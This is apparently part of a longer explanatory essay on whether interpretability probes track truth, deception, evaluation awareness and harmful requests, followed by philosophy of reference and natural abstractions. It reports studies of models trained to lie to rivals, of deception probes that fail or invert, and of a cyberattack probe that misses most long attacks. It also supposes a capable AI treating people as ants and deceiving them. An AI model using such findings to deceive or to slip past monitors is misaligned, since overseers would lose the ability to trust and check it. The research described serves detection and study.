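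How the models were trained also matters. They learned their errors through small changes to the weights, after pretraining had already taught them arithmetic and other facts. When training could change all the weights, the best probe's share on harder questions fell from 76% to 69%. A model that had learned to predict human judgements throughout its training might represent them more prominently than these models represent Bob's errors.

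Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful contexts without decoding the right answer. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that produced unusual patterns. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. All of Bob's prompts contain the name "Bob", so the method might have been detecting the name. But it did worse on tasks where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, which suggests that it detected more than the name.

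### From easy cases to hard ones

Another substitute is to train the probe on questions that people can answer and hope it extends to questions they can't. Christiano and colleagues discuss this as the first thing one would try. Their example of how it might fail is the human simulator, which answers every easy question correctly.

Mallen and colleagues also tested this by training probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluating them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

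| Probe | Training examples | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between averages | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | all questions, without labels | 15% |

The last two rows are a problem for CCS because its main attraction is that it can train on questions nobody can answer, and training on such questions made it much worse. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. When one model was given many different templates instead of one, the share that CCS recovered from easy questions fell from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

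Canavan and colleagues got mixed results with a larger change of subject. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where 0.75 was possible.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how thorough its evaluator is, across a range of levels, so that people can later make a related extrapolation and ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model might learn to aim for the truth as the evaluator improves, or it might learn to predict what a somewhat better-informed person would believe. Both may produce the same answers at the levels available in training.

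In all these tests, the experimenters know the answers even to the "hard" questions, which are hard by a measure they chose, such as the size of the numbers. Good results show that a probe trained on easy questions can still track the truth on harder ones where a rival concept diverges from it. They are evidence about a new case only to the extent that its rival concept resembles those tested. Bad results are more informative, because if a method fails on questions whose answers are known, researchers have no reason to trust it on other hard questions.

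### Truth or the expected answer

A probe can fail this kind of test so badly that the model seems to be hiding the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that an ambiguous training set can produce the same result. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report that value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, its labels are the same whether it is meant to learn the true value or the answer the game calls for.

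In conversations with rivals, those two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. The table gives the AUROC for the true value in these conversations, measured at the model's final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
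| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the probe ranked the examples almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value every time, so the model still represented the truth, though someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might conclude that it had stopped doing so. The last two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the value was, and their probes mostly followed the truth. So the same ambiguous training labels produced a probe for either truth or what people would believe, depending on the model.

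Two probes can also pass the same check but disagree on other data. Jayabahu trained one probe on conversations with allies under a standard prompt and another under a changed prompt. Both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly under the changed prompt, but on conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Separating the labels may not explain the whole gain, because the better probes also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the value, so a probe might read a stored copy of it. When a model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then became perfect. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in that version. The repair also requires labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught lying.

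Other studies have reported deception probes with average scores of about 0.37, well below chance. Jayabahu shows that a score below chance isn't enough to conclude that the truth has disappeared from the activations, but doesn't show that the same ambiguity caused those low scores.

### What deception probes detect

Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts that tell the model to be honest or to deceive, so being told to deceive coincides with lying in their training data. To separate the two, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions, so a high score on such prompt pairs doesn't by itself show that a probe detects lies.

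A similar correlate may explain the results in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Each of its training pairs contains the same answer after different instructions, so only the context makes one of them deceptive. Three of its five probes scored 1.000 on held-out pairs, and the best score on another data set in which the context defines the deception was 0.992. But the best score was 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, in which the answer itself is deceptive. The paper suggests that this difference explains the drop but doesn't test it separately. Model size could also explain the drop, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the same scenarios.

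Grammar can be a correlate too. Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose work Jayabahu calls the closest precedent, found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with a direction that depends on whether a statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear, and on a type the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it mostly ranked true and false statements backwards. A probe trained on all the types together worked well on each of them.

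So a single direction can separate true from false statements across every type tested, but training on one type usually doesn't find it. The result for sycophancy matters most here, because in sycophantic lies the truth differs from what the person wants to hear. Researchers could train on these lies only because they knew which answers were false. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types in the base models, so the separation was weaker before chat training.

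### Longer inputs

The largest practical study concerns a concept that people can label. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of their own probes on short prompts and also tested them on prompts of up to about a million *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

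| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

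Most short prompts that contain a request for an attack also consist mostly of that request, and a probe that averages over tokens measures something closer to the second property. Suppose each token of a 500-token request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. The same request then gives an average of 1.5 in a 1,000-token prompt and about −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking only the highest scores has the opposite fault, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. Averaging over short windows avoids most of both errors. Here the researchers could label long prompts, so they could see what had gone wrong and compare two fixes, a better design and a wider training set, which made training 22 times as expensive. If the concept had been "true but unbelievable to people", the researchers would not have had the labels they needed to discover the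 99.1%.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to build a direction for evaluation awareness in each of six models. In each pair, one prompt announces a real user and the other announces an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated real users' conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

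The two classes came from different data sets, so they also differ in topic and format, and probably in length. Random directions did worse, but that comparison doesn't rule out that the direction responds to the style of benchmark questions. Such cues can be strong: Noël found that just counting words separates another standard test set almost perfectly.

The direction was also only weakly related to what the models wrote. Another language model rated how much awareness of a test each response showed, and the correlation between its ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, the highest correlation was lower than the highest for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no awareness, so there was little variation to predict.

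Steering towards the evaluation side did make models mention tests more often, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the researchers built the steering direction from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it might only make the model more likely to write about evaluators.

Heidari and colleagues know which prompts came from a benchmark, and they could remove the differences in topic and format by presenting the same questions in tests and in real conversations. That would separate "this is a test" from "this looks like a benchmark question". But they want to measure "the model takes this to be a test", and the change would not provide labels for that. A model may mistake a real conversation for a test, or a test for a real conversation, and in those cases the source of the prompt gives the wrong label.

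## From passing every test to referring to the right thing

Suppose researchers find a direction in an image network whose score is high for every cow they can photograph, on grass, sand or snow, and low for everything else. It is tempting to conclude that the direction refers to cows. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

1. The researchers have listed every candidate concept.
2. The intended concept is on the list.
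3. Any two candidates on the list differ on some input.
4. Someone can label those inputs correctly.
5. The direction plays the same role on new inputs as on the tested ones.

Robustness methods are designed to keep a model's answers correct on unfamiliar data, not to establish reference, so they support these assumptions unevenly.

| Assumption | Status in robustness methods |
|---|---|
| The list is complete | Assumed, or limited to the rivals that training happens to produce |
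| The intended concept is on the list | Assumed for the designers' rule; left open for the network's internal concepts |
| Candidates differ on some input | Supplied, if someone can find or build the input |
| Someone can label the input | Assumed |
| The role stays the same | Left open |

Designed shifts mainly help with the third assumption. The fifth hardly arises in a benchmark, because the final answer has the same role on every input, but it matters for internal components, such as the attention heads that behaved differently on training and test strings.

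Completeness is especially doubtful for language models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams written for people are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. Ten well-chosen fraction problems can expose the usual misconceptions about fractions, but a model might have a misconception that no pupil has had.

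A robustness researcher doesn't need to know what a direction refers to, because a classifier that can't tell a cow from a perfect replica works well as long as nobody makes replicas. But a system that acts on that concept of a cow might make replicas itself if they are easier to produce than cows.

Even if all five assumptions hold, the conclusion may not follow. Philosophers have raised several puzzles about how a word or thought comes to refer to one thing rather than another, and these puzzles apply almost unchanged to networks.

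### Goodman and the endless list

Goodman's "grue" shows why no list of candidates can be complete. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two concepts give different predictions for an emerald first examined in 2031.

Each new date produces another rival, so infinitely many fit the evidence. A green emerald first examined in 2031 rules out the 2030 version but not the versions for 2040 or 2050. The earlier counts of rules were finite only because each photograph had a fixed number of attributes.

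Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived by arguing that this depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" be the same concept with green and blue exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so "green" would look contrived to them. The same problem affects any preference for short rules, including Marty and colleagues' compression formula, because a rule's length depends on the language used to describe it.

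Goodman thought we should prefer concepts with a long record of successful predictions. A network's inductive bias similarly helps determine which concepts it uses, but these may not be the ones we would choose.

### Quine and the undetached cow part

W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". All three are present whenever a rabbit is, so pointing at more rabbits won't show which one the word means. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, likewise points out that the physical relations that are supposed to connect a mental state to cows also connect it to cow stages and undetached cow parts.

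The linguist could ask whether one gavagai is the same as another. But the phrase translated as "the same as" might mean "part of the same animal as", and then the answers would fit the rival translation. Likewise, a researcher could check how a network's cow direction affects its counting, but would then have to interpret the counting component too.

The difference can matter in practice, because a system whose goal is more cow stages could keep its existing cows alive longer instead of breeding new ones. Suppose a system has to choose between ten cows that live for one year and five that live for three. The first option has more cows, but the second has more cow-years, 15 compared with 10. Quine could reinterpret "more" as well, so the system's choice wouldn't satisfy him, but it would help designers predict what the system will do.

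### Fodor and the meaning of a mistake

Suppose horses activate a certain concept, and so do cows seen at night. Its response to the cows is a mistake if the concept means "horse", but correct if it means "horse or cow at night". Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses a version with dogs and foxes.

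Robustness researchers avoid the problem because they count any disagreement with their labels as a mistake. But those labels record what the designers meant, which may differ from what a direction in the network represents. If a direction matches the "cow" labels on 98% of photographs, the mismatches on the other 2% could be mistakes about cows or correct detections of something that almost always coincides with cows.

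The training history may not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's example of a student whose teacher trains them to recognise dogs. Just after the last lesson, the student sees a fox and takes it for a dog. The student would have made the same mistake during the lessons, so they may have learned "dog or fox" all along. The teacher's intention to teach "dog" only establishes what the student was supposed to learn. Similarly, a network trained to recognise horses without ever seeing a cow at night may have learned "horse or cow at night", whatever its designers intended.

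### What theories of reference would count as evidence

*Causal theories* hold that a concept refers to whatever causes it in the right way. In one version, only causes under normal conditions count, such as good light and a short distance. Tests in daylight would then be evidence about the referent, and a horse concept's response to cows at night would be a mistake. But someone has to decide which conditions are normal. Even in good light, a horse activates the concept through a pattern on the retina or in the pixels, and a photograph of a horse always contains that pattern too.

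Fodor proposed looking at which responses depend on which. Cows at night activate "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still activate it if cows didn't. This is *asymmetric dependence*, and a network allows a rough test:

1. Retrain a copy until the direction no longer responds to horses, and check whether it still responds to cows at night.
2. Retrain another copy until the direction no longer responds to cows at night, and check whether it still responds to horses.

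If removing the response to horses also removes the response to cows, but not the other way round, that favours "horse". The evidence would be indirect, because retraining can change both responses for unrelated reasons. The theory itself also has trouble excluding causes such as electrodes, which could activate a brain state directly, whether or not horses do. Steering activates a network's internal states in much the same way.

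*Teleological theories* start from what a concept is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most of them derive that function from a history of selection, through evolution or a similar process such as learning. This allows for mistakes, because a thing can have a function it fails to perform, as when a gland fails to produce its hormone.

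For a network, the evidence would come from the training record. Researchers could try to find out which examples strengthened a direction and how its responses reduced the training error. Developers can keep the data and rerun the training, which nobody can do with evolution.

However, the record can be ambiguous in the same way as the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Evolution may have selected its visual system for detecting flies or for detecting black dots, since snapping at dots fed the frog. Similarly, if every cow in training stood on grass, a direction could have reduced the error equally well by tracking cows or by tracking grass.

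PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this inability to assign determinate functions the main objection to such theories. The philosopher Karl Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have no determinate content. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a direction means "cow" or "pasture". Testing the network on a photograph of a cow on sand would show how it responds, but couldn't reveal what the direction refers to if it has no determinate referent. Training the network on that photograph might give the direction one.

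### Putnam and the limits of testing

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have responded identically to any sample of either liquid. Putnam argued that their words for these liquids still referred to different things, because each word was connected to the liquid on the speaker's own planet.

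Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained on photographs from Earth and the other on matching photographs from Twin Earth. Every benchmark, probe and steering experiment will give the same result for both. If Putnam's argument applies to networks, their "water" directions refer to different liquids, and we could discover this only from a record of where the photographs came from. The inference about the cow direction therefore needs a sixth assumption, that a network's responses and internal workings are enough to determine what its concepts refer to. Defenders of teleological theories tend to reject this assumption because they think physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts refer to.

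Asymmetric dependence doesn't resolve such cases. People once couldn't tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart and called both "jade". Anything that stopped one from activating the concept would also have stopped the other, so neither response is more basic.

The difference matters to designers once the system can learn more. A system that can't tell water from XYZ will fill a reservoir with either. If it later learns chemistry, it might treat XYZ as fake water or as a second kind of water. Researchers could test this in advance by telling the system that a sample with all the everyday properties of water has a different composition, then asking whether the sample is water. The answer would show whether the system's concept depends on hidden composition, but not which liquid the concept refers to.

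### Natural abstractions

David Lewis suggested that when several meanings fit the way people use a word, the word refers to the most natural one. On this view, the word "green" refers to green rather than grue, and evidence about what a word refers to includes how the world is organised as well as how people speak.

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, as the critical post *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises it, is that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that we should expect many kinds of minds to converge on them. If this is right, practical learners would never form most of the concepts that fit the data, so there are far fewer candidates than are logically possible.

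Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have almost finished identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. Three yes-or-no answers, for instance, can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 candidates. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the many features inside neural networks that people can recognise, and the success of merging separate networks.

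They then give a precise condition for translating between two minds. A *latent* is a variable that a model infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas inferred from the motion of its molecules. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

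Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas. We can find the temperature by measuring either part, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one part gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

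Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof uses the fact that everything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent. If Alice can work out her latent from either observation, it is part of what they share, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, suppose that any latent Bob could use determines Alice's. Bob could use X₁, because X₁ accounts for any connection between itself and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂.

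Exact natural latents are rare. If two yes-or-no readings agree 90% of the time and all four combinations occur, they have no exact natural latent, because no informative quantity can be worked out with certainty from each reading alone. The theorem therefore allows for error. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and all biases are equally likely at the start. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

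### How much shorter the list becomes

If the hypothesis is right, researchers can probably ignore "grue", but the theorem doesn't separate concepts that coincide completely. In the original photographs of cows and camels, let X₁ be the animal and X₂ the ground. Either one is enough to identify the photograph's class. If they have nothing else in common, the class is a natural latent. Alice could call it "cow" and Bob could call it "grass", and they could translate perfectly between their terms until they saw a cow on sand.

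The two concepts can be separated if X₁ and X₂ are instead photographs of one animal in two places. The species is the same in both, but the ground may differ, so either photograph is enough to work out the species in both but not the ground in both. The data don't need labels, but they must include animals that move between grass and sand, so that species and ground don't always coincide.

Many of the rivals that trouble researchers are also natural in this sense. Grass, gender and people's beliefs all help predict a great deal, so a capable network would probably learn each of them. The hypothesis would rule out the endless strange candidates and leave the ordinary ones. Designed shifts are good at separating those when someone can label the inputs.

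### Objections to natural abstractions

One objection is that redundancy depends on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are both near +5 on a line or both near −5, with small, independent, normally distributed deviations of equal variance. We can tell which side the pair is on from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. But we could also describe the pair by its average position and the distance from one particle to the other. These two quantities are statistically independent, so this description has no redundancy.

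Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the world into variables. Defenders of this assumption say that physics favours variables that each describe one small region. Critics answer that physicists routinely use centres of mass, which depend on the whole object.

Another objection is that a translation can exist without being usable. An encrypted message may completely determine the original, yet be practically impossible to read without the key. Similarly, an AI system's concept might determine ours by a function that nobody can compute. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) lists the question of how natural abstractions are represented as one of the problems still to solve.

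Similar training data could also explain the evidence that networks converge on similar concepts, because today's networks learn mostly from text and photographs that people made and chose. Networks trained on very different measurements would provide a better test.

The concepts that matter most for AI alignment may also be the least natural. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely dealing with concepts such as friendship or goodness. One commenter doubts that even "chair" is natural, since what chairs share is that a person can sit on them.

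Another commenter considers ant traps, which make ants carry poison home as food. We wouldn't normally call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because we don't regard ants as partners in communication. A very capable AI system might regard people the same way. "Honest" and "honest towards one's equals" could then agree on every example from ordinary human conversation but differ in the case that matters most to us, when such a system communicates with people.

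### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks what the concepts behind human values refer to. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as other people's happiness, and they care about how those things really are, not just how they seem.

Suppose an AI system learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if its news shows mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that never appears in the pictures. The system could learn that people mainly want killings kept out of the news. This resembles the human simulator's mistake, and better labels would help.

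Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, the concept "happy ghost" has no referent, so no label for it can be correct and better labels wouldn't help. More ordinary concepts can have the same problem when they depend on a mistaken view of the world. If the system adopts that view, its predictions will be wrong, but a more accurate view may not include the thing the person cares about at all.

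Trees are an easier case because, Wentworth argues, even an alien could notice that many things on Earth share the pattern we call "tree", and that examining one tree provides information about the others. Natural latents are an attempt to make that idea precise. In *The Plan*, Wentworth hopes to find a suitable concept inside an AI system and make it the target of the system's search. A commenter objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI system might not form them naturally.

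### Selecting a concept or training a new one

A benchmark records only a network's answers. Researchers with access to the network's internals can see which concepts it represents and uses, and can test for asymmetric dependence. They may also find candidate concepts that nobody had listed.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories already present in language models' representations and compared them with human labels. ELMo and BERT distinguished small numbers from large ones. The paper treats a match between a category and a known concept as strong evidence that the concept, or a similar one, is prominent in the model. But the method can miss concepts that are present, and the categories it finds may depend on the design of the probe.

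The designed shifts used in robustness research are also good tests for internal concepts, but the response to a failure differs. Researchers can correct a new classifier that mislabels a cow on sand by training it on more such photographs. If they are only selecting among existing directions, they have to reject one that fails the same test and try another, and there may be no suitable one. The CoinRun agent, for example, may have had no concept of the coin to select. Mueller and colleagues' results also favoured trained probes over existing features when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

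When there are many features to choose from, some will also match the labels by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, each of which gives random yes-or-no answers. On average, 64 of them will match any ten labels perfectly. With 20 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.06. But real features aren't random, and adding labels won't rule out a feature that tracks grass if the cows are always on grass.

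One potential advantage of selecting an existing concept over training a new classifier is that the network's earlier training shaped the concept's behaviour, so it needn't reproduce mistakes in the labels used to find it. But selecting with labels from easy cases could still pick out the human simulator's concept instead of truth.
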